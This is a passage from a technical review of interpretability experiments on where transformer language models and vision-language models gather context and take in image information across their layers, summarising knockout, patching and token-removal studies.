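Some experiments suggest that the first layer's attention matters most. Kim, Na and colleagues (2025), in *First Attentions Last*, removed the attention part of one GPT-2 layer at a time and measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. Removing it from the first layer raised perplexity far more than removing it from any later one. The gradients, which show how strongly a small change at some point in the model would affect the prediction, were also largest for the first attention output on all four text collections tested. The researchers also trained models in which the feed-forward part of every later layer receives the first layer's attention output instead of its own layer's, and these had slightly lower perplexity than the standard design.

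But every later layer builds on the first, so damage there spreads through the whole stack, whatever the first layer contributes. Its main role may be very local, joining the pieces of a word. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) tested words artificially split in two, such as "po" and "or". The experiment copied the output of layer 1's attention at the second piece from one prompt into another with a different first piece ("err" and "or"). This closed 50.8% of the gap between the two prompts' hidden states at layer 30. The same operation closed only 6.2% with pairs of whole words, such as "the cat" and "a cat". Layer 1 therefore moves some information between words, but its effect is about eight times as large between pieces of the same word. A model has to join these pieces before it can understand a question, but doing so is not the same as finding the relevant sentence in a document.

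Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, put the end of gathering much earlier than the other studies do. They describe three phases: broad mixing of information in the first 20% of the layers, a middle phase up to 85% in which mixing stops, and a final phase of refinement. In the middle phase, the norm of the first token's hidden state becomes hundreds or thousands of times that of the others, and most heads attend heavily to that token. That token's value vector is close to zero, so these heads add almost nothing. The researchers stopped this in Llama-3-8B by removing the first layer's feed-forward output at the first token, which cut the share of heads favouring that token from between 85% and 100% to zero.

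This explains well why many heads are idle in the middle layers, but it does not show that mixing stops there. The researchers counted a head as favouring the first token if it gave that token at least 30% of its attention, averaged over all positions. Such a head can still spend most of its attention elsewhere, or be idle at nearly every position and carry something important at one. Mamidanna and colleagues found that the same model transfers numbers at 47% to 50% of its depth, in the middle of this phase, and that a handful of heads carry out nearly all of the transfer. An average over heads and positions can easily miss so few heads.

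The boundaries may also depend on the model's design. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) finds the same three phases in a standard transformer, but suggests that designs that filter information at every layer have a less abrupt middle phase.

### What the upper layers add to earlier tokens

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. On ten school maths problems, they skipped one layer at a time, only at earlier positions, and measured how much this changed the computation at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had hardly any effect, except for a few layers at the very top. The layers in the second half did matter for predicting the next word at their own position.

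This resembles freezing more than blocking. In a stricter test on single prompts, the researchers replaced one token's hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B with an average state. All the tokens of a sum mattered until about the middle layer and had little effect after that. The result was less clear for a question that required combining two facts, but the second half of the layers again contributed little.

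They also compared two sizes of Qwen 2.5 by training a linear function to predict the 14-billion-parameter model's hidden states from those of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The predictions were best between layers at the same relative depth. The larger model seems to spread similar steps over more layers, which partly justifies comparing models of one family by relative depth.

If the upper layers at an earlier token mainly serve to predict the word after it, their hidden states should be less useful for finding out what the text says. *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this. It trains a compressor called ComprExIT, which turns a text into a quarter as many vectors as it has tokens, for a language model to read instead. ComprExIT passes the text through an unchanged model and learns how much to take from each layer's hidden states. It learned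 to rely mostly on layers before layer 10 and gave later layers consistently low weights. The main experiments used models with 16 and 28 layers, where layer 10 is 63% and 36% of the way through, so layer 10 isn't necessarily very early.

The researchers also trained versions that could use only one layer of the 16-layer model. The F1 score measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

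| Hidden states used | Relative depth | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vectors only | 0% | 44.5 |
| Layer 5 | 31% | 61.4 |
| Layer 9 | 56% | 63.9 |
| Layer 14 | 88% | 60.7 |
| Last layer | 100% | 49.4 |
| All layers, with learned weights | – | 66.6 |

The best layers depended on the task and the token. Middle layers worked best for questions whose answer is a phrase in the text, while early and late layers contributed more to questions that require reasoning. ComprExIT took more from the middle layers for names, nouns, adjectives and numbers. For most other words, the first few layers were usually enough. Because Ye and colleagues compressed the texts without knowing the questions, the weights show at which layers a text's own tokens are most informative, but don't directly show at which layers a question's tokens collect that information.

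### Several steps and long answers

Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models gather context in higher layers for harder questions, even though such questions might require a model to finish one step before starting the next. They calculated an average depth, weighting each layer by its influence on later tokens. This average did not increase with the difficulty of competition maths problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine, though the study used only 20 examples per level. The results of Yang and colleagues don't necessarily contradict this. They show that a model can learn two rules at different depths, but not that a third rule would take it deeper.

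Removing whole layers hurts mathematics more than recall. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025), removing a single layer lowered accuracy on trivia questions by at most 10% to 30%, but removing certain critical layers lowered accuracy on mathematics by 60% to 80%. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that school maths depends heavily on middle and deep layers, in models with and without a reasoning mode. But removing a layer also removes its feed-forward part, so these drops may come from lost calculation at the last position, after the model has already gathered the numbers.

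Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives them much more text to draw on. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from the hidden states of its reasoning. Classifiers that could weigh all positions of the reasoning against each other succeeded in the second half of DeepSeek-R1's layers and in the last three quarters of the layers of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. Classifiers that read a single position did little better than chance, so the information seems to be at particular tokens rather than at every position.

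The final answer then draws on this text repeatedly. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The heads that paid most attention from the answer to the reasoning were in layers 8 to 16 of 32 in the Llama version, and in layers 14 to 22 and 12 to 20 of 28 in the two Qwen versions. As the model wrote its answer, the attention of several of these heads moved through the reasoning roughly in step, often stopping near words such as "wait", where the model had begun to check its result. Changing the hidden states of key reasoning tokens could also change the answer, so the model did depend on them. In these models, the middle layers gather context anew for each word of the answer. The model therefore has to keep the reasoning in the KV cache at those layers until the answer is complete, even if the upper layers no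 longer need it for the current word.

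## At what depth does image, video and sound information reach the words?

In most tests of vision-language models, the picture comes before the question. The last position can then get image information directly from the image tokens, or the question's tokens can take it in first and pass it on. Experiments have placed this transfer anywhere from the first attention layer to a little past the middle of the model's layers. Much of this spread is explained by the experiments using different models and questions and often measuring different things.

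### Two drops in the LLaVA models

Zhang and colleagues tested four models of the LLaVA family. LLaVA-1.5-13B has 40 layers, while LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B and Llama3-LLaVA-NEXT-8B have 32 each. The questions came from GQA, a collection of questions about photographs, and each had a single word or phrase as its answer. They were of six types, averaging about 920 questions each. Three types offered two options, such as "wood or metal". The other three were about where something was in the picture, what two objects had in common, and whether certain objects were present. The analysis covered only questions that the model answered correctly.

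The researchers blocked one route at a time, across nine neighbouring layers. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, stopping the last position from drawing on the image had almost no effect, except a slight one on questions about where something was. Stopping it from drawing on the question lowered the right answer's probability by up to about 30%, with the drop in the middle layers for all six question types. Stopping the question's tokens from drawing on the image had the largest effect. It produced the two drops, of about 60% at layers 0 to 4 of 40 (0% to 10% of the depth) and about 21% around layer 10 (25% of the depth). The second drop was smaller for questions that compared two objects or asked whether objects were present.

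To find out what information moves in each stage, Zhang and colleagues divided the image patches into those that contained the objects in the question and those that didn't. Blocking the patches without the objects caused most of the first drop, and blocking the object patches caused most of the second. They conclude that the question's tokens first receive general information about the whole picture, and then details of the relevant objects. Around the middle layers, the probability that the logit lens gives for the lowercase answer rises from near 0 to between 20% and 70%.

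The evidence for the first stage is weaker than the size of the drop suggests. If the objects fill only a small part of the picture, blocking the rest removes most of the links to the image. The probability may then fall because of this disruption, rather than because the question's tokens lack a general impression of the scene. Zhang and colleagues did rule out the explanation that the result depends on a few image tokens with unusually long vectors, which may hold information about the whole picture instead of their own patch. Leaving out these tokens, an average of 3.3 of 576, did not change the result.

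The other three models showed the same order of events, but their curves differed. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first drop was much smaller. Llama3-LLaVA-NEXT-8B had only one visible drop, and the two stages appeared only when the researchers blocked the object patches and the other patches separately.

The position of the answer options in a question also affects which of its words receive the image information. When two options stood at the end of the question, the second stage carried much more information to the correct option than to the incorrect one. Blocking the last position from drawing on the incorrect option raised the correct answer's probability. When the options stood in the middle, as in "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?", most of the image information went to the question's other words. This fits the causal mask, which prevents an option in the middle from drawing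 on the words after it.

Zhang and colleagues also gave Vicuna-13B, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5-13B, detailed captions in place of the pictures. The last position drew directly on the caption in the lower layers, which it hardly did with images. The depths measured for text therefore may not apply to pictures, even when the underlying language model is the same.

### The first layer and the object's own tokens

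Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found an even earlier step. Their questions required a model to recognise something and recall a fact about it, such as which city a building is in. They measured how much each image token contributes to the last token of a phrase such as "this building". The measure includes the value vectors, so it avoids the main weakness of an attention map. In LLaVA-7B, the contributions were highest in the first attention layer and came mainly from roughly the last 36 of the 576 image tokens.

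With 24 patches to a row, these tokens cover the bottom row and a half of the image, where the building is unlikely to be. Basu and colleagues suggest that they may summarise the image information relevant to the question. But the first layer reads the image tokens before they have attended to each other in the language model, so any summary would have to come from the vision encoder, which has not processed the question. The last image tokens are also closest to the text, and a general bias towards nearby tokens would produce the same pattern. The result is good evidence that information moves in the first layer, but it does little to show that this information is relevant to the question.

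A second experiment tested which layers the answer depends on. The researchers replaced "this building" with a name such as "Taj Mahal", which made the original answer unlikely, and then restored the outputs of a few layers from the normal run. In LLaVA, restoring feed-forward outputs in layers 1 to 4 had the largest effect. In the underlying language model, which was given a text version of the questions, layers 4 to 7 had the largest effect. Because the swap changed only the words, restoring the early layers may partly bring back the words "this building" rather than information from the image. Information moved from the phrase to the last position mainly in layers 16 and 17 of 32 (50% to 53% of the model's depth), about where Zhang and colleagues saw it.

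*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* examined where image information is before it reaches the words. The vision encoder mixes the patches, so information about a cup could in principle be anywhere in the 576 image tokens. In 4,318 simple photographs containing a small object, the researchers replaced selected image tokens with an average token. Replacing the object's tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 33 tokens, made LLaVA-1.5 omit the object from 72% of the descriptions that had mentioned it. On a smaller set of questions such as "What is on the bed?", 87% of the right answers became wrong. Replacing the few tokens whose vectors are unusually long removed the object from only 5% of the descriptions and made only 3% of the right answers wrong. Most of the information about an object therefore stays at the object's own position.

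In the same study, blocking attention showed that the last position takes object information directly from these tokens in the middle to late layers. Zhang and colleagues found almost no such direct transfer in a closely related model.

### Descriptions depend on the middle layers

Describing a picture requires much more information from it than a one-word answer does. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) gave the 80-layer InternVL2-76B 80 photographs and the instruction "describe the image". To measure the damage from a knockout, they had GPT-4 list the objects in the descriptions produced with and without the knockout, then calculated an F1 score from the overlap. GPT-4 agreed with human raters about 96% of the time on whether a description mentioned an object. A score of about 0.8 means no damage, because GPT-4 does not always match objects consistently.

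| Links to the image that the researchers cut | F1 |
|---|---|
| From the generated words, in all layers | 0.4 |
| From the instruction's tokens, in all layers | 0 |
| From either or both, but only outside layers 20 to 40 | 0.75–0.81 |

The first row shows that the few tokens of a generic instruction take up enough information from the picture for a rough description. The second row is harder to interpret because, in the published examples, the model replied that it could not describe images at all. The instruction's tokens may therefore determine whether the model responds as if there is a picture to describe, and a refusal does not show how much information the generated words could have drawn directly from the picture.

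The third row gives the depth. InternVL2 could describe the pictures almost normally when text tokens had access to the image only between 25% and 50% of the way up. In another test, Kaduri and colleagues cut the links from a chosen layer to the top. The score rose steeply as that layer moved from 20 to 40, and cutting the links after layer 40 made hardly any difference. LLaVA-1.5-7B needed a larger share of its layers, from 4 to 20 of 32 (13% to 63%).

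These models could evidently do without the layers in which Zhang and colleagues found their largest drop. In InternVL2's first few layers, the generated words attended strongly to the image, yet blocking that attention did little harm, which shows that attention maps can mislead. Part of the conflict comes from the choice of models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which both studies tested, the first drop was small. The studies also used different measures. A large relative drop in probability need not change the answer, and F1 depends only on what the model writes.

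When the generated words lost access to the image, the objects that disappeared from the description were often details, such as a smartphone in someone's hand. Kaduri and colleagues located 231 of these objects in 68 photographs. In the middle layers, attention from the words for an object peaked on the object or within one token of it in almost 73% of cases. So a description seems to take its rough outline from the instruction's tokens and many of its details directly from the image tokens.

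### Dividing the effect among the layers

The drops from knocking out different layers do not add up to a total, so they cannot show each layer's share of the transfer. *Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?* (2026) solves this with pairs of pictures that call for opposite answers to the same yes/no question. The model processes picture A up to layer k. The researchers then replace the hidden states of the image tokens with those from picture B and let the model continue. The text tokens keep what they have already taken from A, but in later layers they can take image information only from B.

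Let m be the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", and suppose that "yes" is right for A. The amount of the effect that has reached the text by layer k is

C(k) = ½ · { [m(text A, image B) − m(B)] + [m(A) − m(text B, image A)] }

In an invented example, m is 4 for picture A and −4 for picture B, so the total effect is 8. After a swap at layer 11, m is 2 for A's text with B's image and −2 for B's text with A's image. C(11) is then ½ · (6 + 6) = 6, so 75% of the effect has reached the text. If C(10) was 2, layer 11 contributed 4 of the 8, or half. The contributions of all layers add up to the total by construction.

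A few layers carried most of the effect. In Qwen3.5-4B, layers 11 and 15 of 32 (34% and 47% depth) carried 71% of it, and layer 11 alone carried almost half. In the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, two layers carried 83%. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, layers 8, 10 and 11 of 32 (25% to 34% depth) carried 72%. The design of the Qwen3.5 models may exaggerate the concentration, because they mix ordinary attention layers with layers that need less computation, and their main transfer layers are ordinary ones. But the effect was also concentrated in LLaVA, which has ordinary attention in every layer.

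The researchers checked these results with a separate intervention that inserted the other picture's states for one layer only. The main layers were the same as before in both Qwen3.5 models. When the researchers used unrelated pictures instead of matched pairs, layer 11 of Qwen3.5-4B still had 47% of the effect.

The method would probably miss a general first stage like the one Zhang and colleagues describe. It measures only the difference between two pictures, so information that reaches the text equally from both cancels out. Early information can also lose its influence in the swapped run. If a detail from A reaches the text in layer 2, and information from the same spot reaches it again in layer 11, after the swap, the second detail comes from B and may override the first. The method would then attribute the detail to layer 11. Its results therefore fit well with the second drop, at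 25% of the depth of LLaVA-1.5-13B, but provide little evidence about the first.

### An estimate in bits

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, tried to measure the amount of information instead of the effect of an intervention. After each layer, they averaged the hidden states of all image tokens into one vector and those of the question's tokens into another. Then they estimated how much the two vectors reveal about the answer, and split the total into four parts:

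I = R + U(image) + U(question) + S

R is the information available from either vector alone, each U is the information available only from that vector, and S is the information available only from the two combined. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, tested on the same six types of GQA question, the part unique to the image was usually highest at layer 0 or 1 of 32 and then fell. The part unique to the question's tokens began to rise sharply around layer 19 (59% depth) and made up about 82% of the total at the end. Wu and colleagues conclude that visual information enters the question's tokens mainly in layers 0 to 10 (up to 31% depth), and that later layers process it as language.

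But the numbers cannot be correct as amounts of information. For questions about left and right, the four parts add up to about 20 bits at the last layer. A choice between two answers contains at most 1 bit, and 20 bits would require about a million equally likely answers. S is also below 2% at the end according to the abstract, but averages about 6% in the detailed results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The shape of the curves may still be informative, but the curves are weak evidence about particular layers because averaging all image tokens removes most of the information about which object is where. The part unique to the image could also shrink because the image tokens themselves change, even if no information moves to the question. Wu and colleagues tested their account by blocking the question's tokens from attending to the image in all layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B. They expected the part unique to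 the image, the combined part and the total to rise, but all three rose for only two of the six question types.

### Is there a direct route from the image to the answer?

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found that image information can reach the last position directly or through the question's tokens, and that the task largely decides which route models use. They asked Qwen3-VL-4B the same question about two pictures with different answers. Then they ran it on the first picture, but replaced the hidden states of the question's tokens, in all layers, with those from the second. An answer that fits the first picture indicates the direct route, and one that fits the second indicates the route through the question.

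| Task | Answers that followed the text states, drawings of simple shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0% | 3% |
| Relating two objects ("left of") | 98% | 91% |
| Locating one object in the picture | 0% | 90% |

When the question was about relations between objects, the image information moved to the question's tokens in intermediate layers, and replacing the image tokens after that no longer affected the answer. When the model had to name an object, the image tokens continued to affect the answer until much later layers. In the location task, the path the information took depended on the type of picture. Salazar and colleagues suggest this is because the model must first find the right object in a crowded photograph, whereas a drawing with a single shape requires no search.

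The prompt can also change the route. When the prompt listed the possible answers, much of the information for naming an object went through the question's tokens. Rewording the question without changing the task did not have this effect. The prompt's effect probably explains a good part of the conflict between the earlier studies. Half of Zhang and colleagues' question types listed two options, and others involved relations or locations in photographs. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* asked for the name of a single object, with no options.

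The choice of method explains another part. Salazar and colleagues also knocked out the direct link between the last position and the image in every layer. Accuracy on naming objects did not fall, and it rose by 1.4 percentage points on photographs, although the patching test had shown the model relying on this link. The question's tokens apparently hold a spare copy of the information. To test this, they replaced the picture with random noise and gave the question's tokens their hidden states from the normal run. The right answer still ranked first among the permitted ones in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. Knocking out the direct link can therefore show that a model can do without it, but not that the model normally does.

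Cutting the link from the image to the question's tokens had larger effects. On photographs, accuracy fell by 35 percentage points for relations, 18 for locations and only 3 for naming.

The same caution applies to *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, in which cutting every direct link to the image left accuracy unchanged, and to *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026), which traced how vision-language models reach verdicts about safety. In the second paper, blocking the last position from drawing on the image in all layers preserved at least 92% of the difference in verdict between two paired pictures, while blocking the text after the image from drawing on it preserved only 24% to 56%. Information moved from this text to the last position largely through the same attention heads whether the inputs differed in a picture or in a word. Of the 20 most important heads for each kind of difference,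 12 to 16 were shared, compared with about 1 to 4 expected by chance.

Patching can also miss information, because it shows only whether the text or the image prevails when the two conflict. The experiment with random noise showed that the text states contained the answer even when they had no influence on naming. Salazar and colleagues also did not patch the special tokens that mark the parts of a prompt, and some information may pass through those.

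### Long answers return to the image

Most of these experiments examined only the first word of an answer. *What's in the Image?* also looked at later words, and its results suggest that models go back to the image for details as they generate text. *Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?* confirms this for questions that need several steps of reasoning. It tested Qwen3.5-4B, which has 32 layers, on mathematics problems from MMStar, a benchmark of questions about images. At layer 16, only 1.3% of the image's effect on the first word still depended on the image tokens. The researchers then let the model process the prompt and write its first token normally, but blocked all further generated tokens from reading the image from layer 16 on. Accuracy fell from 76% to 57%. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the same test from layer 20 of 36 lowered accuracy from 72% to 55%.

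One problem showed a table of ferry fares and asked for the difference between two car fares. With access to the image, Qwen3-VL-4B found the correct fares of $7 and $5. Without late access, it used $3 and $2 from the bicycle column.

The researchers also checked whether the prompt's text tokens already held such details. They asked Qwen3-VL-4B for four facts from pictures, but let the new question draw only on the earlier prompt's text tokens. The model got none right, compared with all four when it could read the image. The sample is small, but the result fits the larger test.

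The image tokens did not need further processing, however. When the researchers stopped updating them at layer 16 of Qwen3.5-4B but left them readable, accuracy on the mathematics problems was 75%. Similarly, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that freezing earlier text tokens did less harm than destroying them. A depth measured on one-word answers can therefore be a bad guide to when a model could drop the image altogether.

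Experiments therefore have to separate reading the question from writing the answer. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) blocks access to the image separately for each. It also accounts for conversations, where tokens from an earlier turn may already hold image information in the KV cache and keep it even when the current question can't access the image.

### How much of the disagreement remains

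The table lists the depths at which each study found image information moving to text tokens.

| Study | Model | Task | Instrument | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | LLaVA-7B | Facts about a pictured thing | Attention weighted by values | First layer |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Short answers | Knockout, nine layers at a time | 0–10%, then about 25% |
| Wu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Short answers | Estimated information | Up to 31% |
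| *Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?* | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Yes or no | Swapped image states | Mostly 25–34% |
| *Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?* | Qwen3.5-4B | Yes or no | Swapped image states | Mostly 34–47% |
| Kaduri and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Description | Knockout outside a range | 13–63% |
| Kaduri and colleagues | InternVL2-76B | Description | Knockout outside a range | 25–50% |

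Three of these studies use LLaVA-1.5-7B, so tasks and methods can be compared on a single model. All three ranges include 25% to 31% of the model's depth. The wider range for descriptions is unsurprising because a description needs many details and because Kaduri and colleagues looked for a sufficient range rather than the layers that contribute most. With the same method and questions, the main layers were deeper in Qwen3.5-4B than in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

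The disagreement is mainly about the first tenth of the model's layers. Information clearly moves to the words there, and blocking it sharply lowers the probability of the right answer in LLaVA-1.5-13B. But InternVL2 describes pictures almost normally without it, and nobody has shown what the early information contains. The better-supported estimate is that the details that decide an answer reach the words about a quarter to a half of the way through the layers.

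### Video and sound

With video, the model may also have to combine several frames before it can answer. Under the causal mask, only later frames can draw on earlier ones. For instance, the later frames could already represent whether a door is opening or closing before the question's tokens draw on them. *Map the Flow*, a study of video models by Kim, Kim and Han, found that information passes between frames first and then to the question. *Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?* lists *Map the Flow* among the knockout studies that trace the transfer to the question through shallow and middle layers.

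The pattern is less tidy for individual words. In *From Vision to Language* (2026), models had to choose between two captions for a video, labelled A and B. The researchers blocked selected groups of words within the captions from drawing on the video, and measured the change in log-probability:

Δ = log P(blocked) − log P(normal)

With natural logarithms, a Δ of −1 would mean that the caption kept about 37% of its probability. The drops were largest in Qwen2.5-VL, but they grew and shrank repeatedly from layer to layer rather than forming one or two clear stages. One likely reason is that when only a few words are blocked, the same information can still flow from the video through the caption's other words. Zhang and colleagues usually blocked the whole question at once, which removes most of these alternative routes and gives smoother curves.

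Audio-visual models also turn sound into tokens and process them in the same sequence. If the sound comes after the frames, the causal mask lets the sound tokens attend to the frames, and the question can then receive visual information through the sound tokens. Blocking only the question's attention to the frames would leave this route open. The picture and the sound may also contain the same information, as when a dog is both visible and barking, so a small effect from blocking one of them doesn't show that the model ignores it. Testing whether the model uses the sound requires questions that only the sound can answer. The depths in the table come from models that processed pictures without sound, so they are at best a first guess for where sound reaches the words.

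## After which layer can a model do without the image tokens?

Once the image details needed for an answer have reached the text tokens, a model may be able to run its remaining layers on text alone. Researchers have tested this by deleting all image tokens at a chosen layer. From around the middle layers, deletion doesn't harm yes-or-no answers, but it can ruin longer ones. Other experiments instead keep the image tokens out of the first few layers, and models still seem to perform well.

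### How much the layers change an image token

Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, followed image and text tokens through LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. One of their measures is matrix entropy. It shows over how many directions a layer's hidden states spread out:

S = −Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ

The λ are the eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1, of the matrix of products between all pairs of hidden states. S is 0 if all states lie along one line and log 100 if they spread evenly over 100 directions. The second measure estimates how many numbers are needed to describe the differences between neighbouring states. The third is the average angle between a token's change in one layer and its change in the next.

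For image tokens, all three measures levelled off after a short initial phase, while those for text tokens kept fluctuating. Ghosh and colleagues write in one part of the paper that this levelling-off happens in the early layers, and in another that it happens in the middle layers. The measures also describe only the overall shape of the set of states. Rotating every state in the same way would leave the first two measures unchanged, but later layers might process the rotated states quite differently.

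In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between each token's hidden state and its starting vector, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In nine models that combined a language model with a separately trained vision encoder, image tokens often stayed above 0.8 up to the middle layers, while text tokens often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. In Qwen2-VL-7B, however, image tokens fell from 0.96 to 0.10. Its developers had also trained the language model on images, whereas Krojer and colleagues trained only the adapter in their nine models, which may partly explain why image tokens changed so little in those models.

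The image tokens' vectors were also much longer than those of text tokens, often 10 to 100 times as long. The same update from a layer turns a long vector less than a short one. Adding a vector of length 1 at a right angle turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, but one of length 100 by only 0.6 degrees. A high cosine similarity therefore doesn't prove that the layers add nothing useful.

Ghosh and colleagues tested this more directly by combining states from different layers. For example, they might take the text tokens' states after layer 15 and the image tokens' states after layer 5, then run the remaining layers on both, so that the image tokens in effect skip ten layers. The captions kept almost the same meaning however many layers the image tokens skipped, with a similarity to the original captions of about 1.0. When the text tokens skipped layers instead, the captions became steadily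 less similar as the number of skipped layers grew.

The test is easy to pass, because the text tokens have already drawn on the normal image states up to layer 15. The similarity score also compares the overall meaning of two captions, so a wrong number or colour would hardly affect it. *Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?* reports a harder test. Freezing the image tokens at layer 8 lowered accuracy on MMStar problems by 20 to 33 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B (32 layers) and Qwen3-VL-4B (36 layers). Freezing them at layers 15 and 19 lowered it by at most 4 points. The layers in between evidently still change the image tokens in ways these problems require.

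### Does the text absorb the image?

A different approach is to measure how much of the image tokens' content the text tokens could reproduce. Ou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Becomes Text*, approximated each image token's hidden state in LLaVA-1.5-7B by a weighted sum of the text tokens' states. Their measure of absorption is

absorption = 1 − ‖V − V̂‖² / ‖V‖²

where V contains the image tokens' states, measured from the average text state, and V̂ contains the approximations. On POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is present, absorption rose almost steadily from 0.008 to 0.209 over the 32 layers. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, it rose from 0.017 to 0.396. With about 30 text tokens and 4,096 numbers per state, random text states would reach only about 0.007.

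Most image tokens became easier to reproduce, but a few remained distinct even in deep layers. These few may hold details that never reached the text tokens, though answering the question may not have required those details.

Absorption is a poor measure of when the image tokens become unnecessary. On POPE, nearly four fifths of the image tokens' variation still lies outside the text states at the last layer, yet the same model can answer most POPE questions without image tokens from layer 14 onward. Image and text tokens also pass through the same layers, which could make their states more alike even if no information moved from the image to the text. Comparing the image tokens with text states from a run on a different image would show how much of the similarity is specific to the image.

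### Removing all image tokens at one layer

Ghosh and colleagues deleted the image tokens after a chosen layer and asked the models for an option's letter, the letter with the option's text, or a caption, using the same pictures for all three. As the deletion moved to earlier layers, accuracy on letters declined gradually, and it declined much more when the text also had to match. Captions were much worse when the tokens were deleted in the lowest layers, and came close to normal only when the tokens stayed until late layers. LLaVA recovered best as the deletion moved to later layers, and InternVL worst.

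Some of this difference comes from how easy each answer is to guess. A model that picks one of four letters at random is right a quarter of the time without seeing the picture, but it can't guess a caption. Still, experiments with more exact figures also show that models need the image until a later layer when the answer is longer. The GQA results in the table come from Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VisiPruner*, and the others from *Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?*.

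| Model | Task | First layer without image tokens | Relative depth | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Yes or no | 12 of 24 | 50% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Yes or no | 16 of 32 | 50% | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Yes or no | 20 of 36 | 56% | +0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Yes or no | 14 of 32 | 44% | −0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | GQA, a word or phrase | 20 of 32 | 63% | −2.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | GQA, a word or phrase | 26 of 32 | 81% | −0.04 |
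| Qwen3.5-4B | Mathematics, worked out | 16 of 32 | 50% | −19 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Mathematics, worked out | 20 of 36 | 56% | −22 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B appears to need the image tokens until layer 14 for one task and until between layers 20 and 26 for another. The most likely reason is that the tasks require different forms of answer. Many GQA questions ask the model to name something, and Salazar and colleagues found that naming an object depends on the image tokens until a much later layer than judging a relation does. A GQA answer may also take several tokens, and the model can attend to the image tokens again for each one.

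The losses in mathematics occur almost entirely because the generated words can no longer draw on the image. In Qwen3.5-4B, deleting the image tokens lowered accuracy exactly as much as blocking only the generated words from the image. Accuracy on logic problems fell from 70% to 56%, but accuracy on science problems did not fall. Freezing the image tokens instead of deleting them recovered nearly all of the loss in Qwen3.5-4B and 87% of it in Qwen3-VL-4B.

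Fan and colleagues removed the image tokens from the KV cache in selected layers while LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote its answers. On MM-Vet, a test with longer answers, the model normally scored 31.2. Removing the image from all 32 layers lowered the score to 26.1, and the score for reading text in pictures fell from 23.9 to 13.5. Removing it only from layers 1 to 8 raised the overall score to 33.8, while removing it only from layers 9 to 15 lowered it to 28.3. Removing it only from layers 26 to 32 made almost no difference. When writing long answers, this model seems to use the image mainly in its middle layers, although the experiment didn't test layers 16 to 25 separately.

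How researchers remove the image also affects the measured accuracy. *Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?* compared two ways of overwriting image states with zeros in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Resetting them after every layer gave an accuracy 35 points higher than zeroing them once and letting later layers process the result. Neither method leaves any image information, so the difference must come from the disturbance that the overwritten states cause. Deleting the tokens avoids this problem.

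### What fine-tuning restores

A model may do badly without image tokens in its upper layers only because it was trained with them there. Ghosh and colleagues therefore fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B that drop the image tokens at various depths. They trained each version to reproduce the full model's answers, using LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights.

For captions of everyday photographs, this restored most of the similarity to the full model at most depths, though not when the cut came very early. It helped much less on ChartQA, where the models answered questions about charts without a list of options. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the scoring gives no credit for a nearly correct number. But a chart question also needs much more from the picture than a plausible caption does, because it often depends on one small detail. If that detail hasn't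 reached the text tokens before the cut, training the upper layers can't recover it.

Fine-tuning also made the shortened models less sensitive to how they choose each next word, such as by taking the most probable one or by sampling. The savings in computation grew almost in proportion to the number of layers without image tokens, and nearly all came during prefill. Generating the answer took about as much computation as before.

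When Ghosh and colleagues removed the image tokens after an early layer, the models were right more often if they answered directly than if they first wrote a summary, a caption and a line of reasoning. Compared with the full model's output, the caption changed most, followed by the reasoning and then the summary. However, a damaged explanation did not always lead to a wrong conclusion, so the written reasoning is an unreliable sign of whether the answer depended on the later layers.

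### Choosing the layer in advance or for each question

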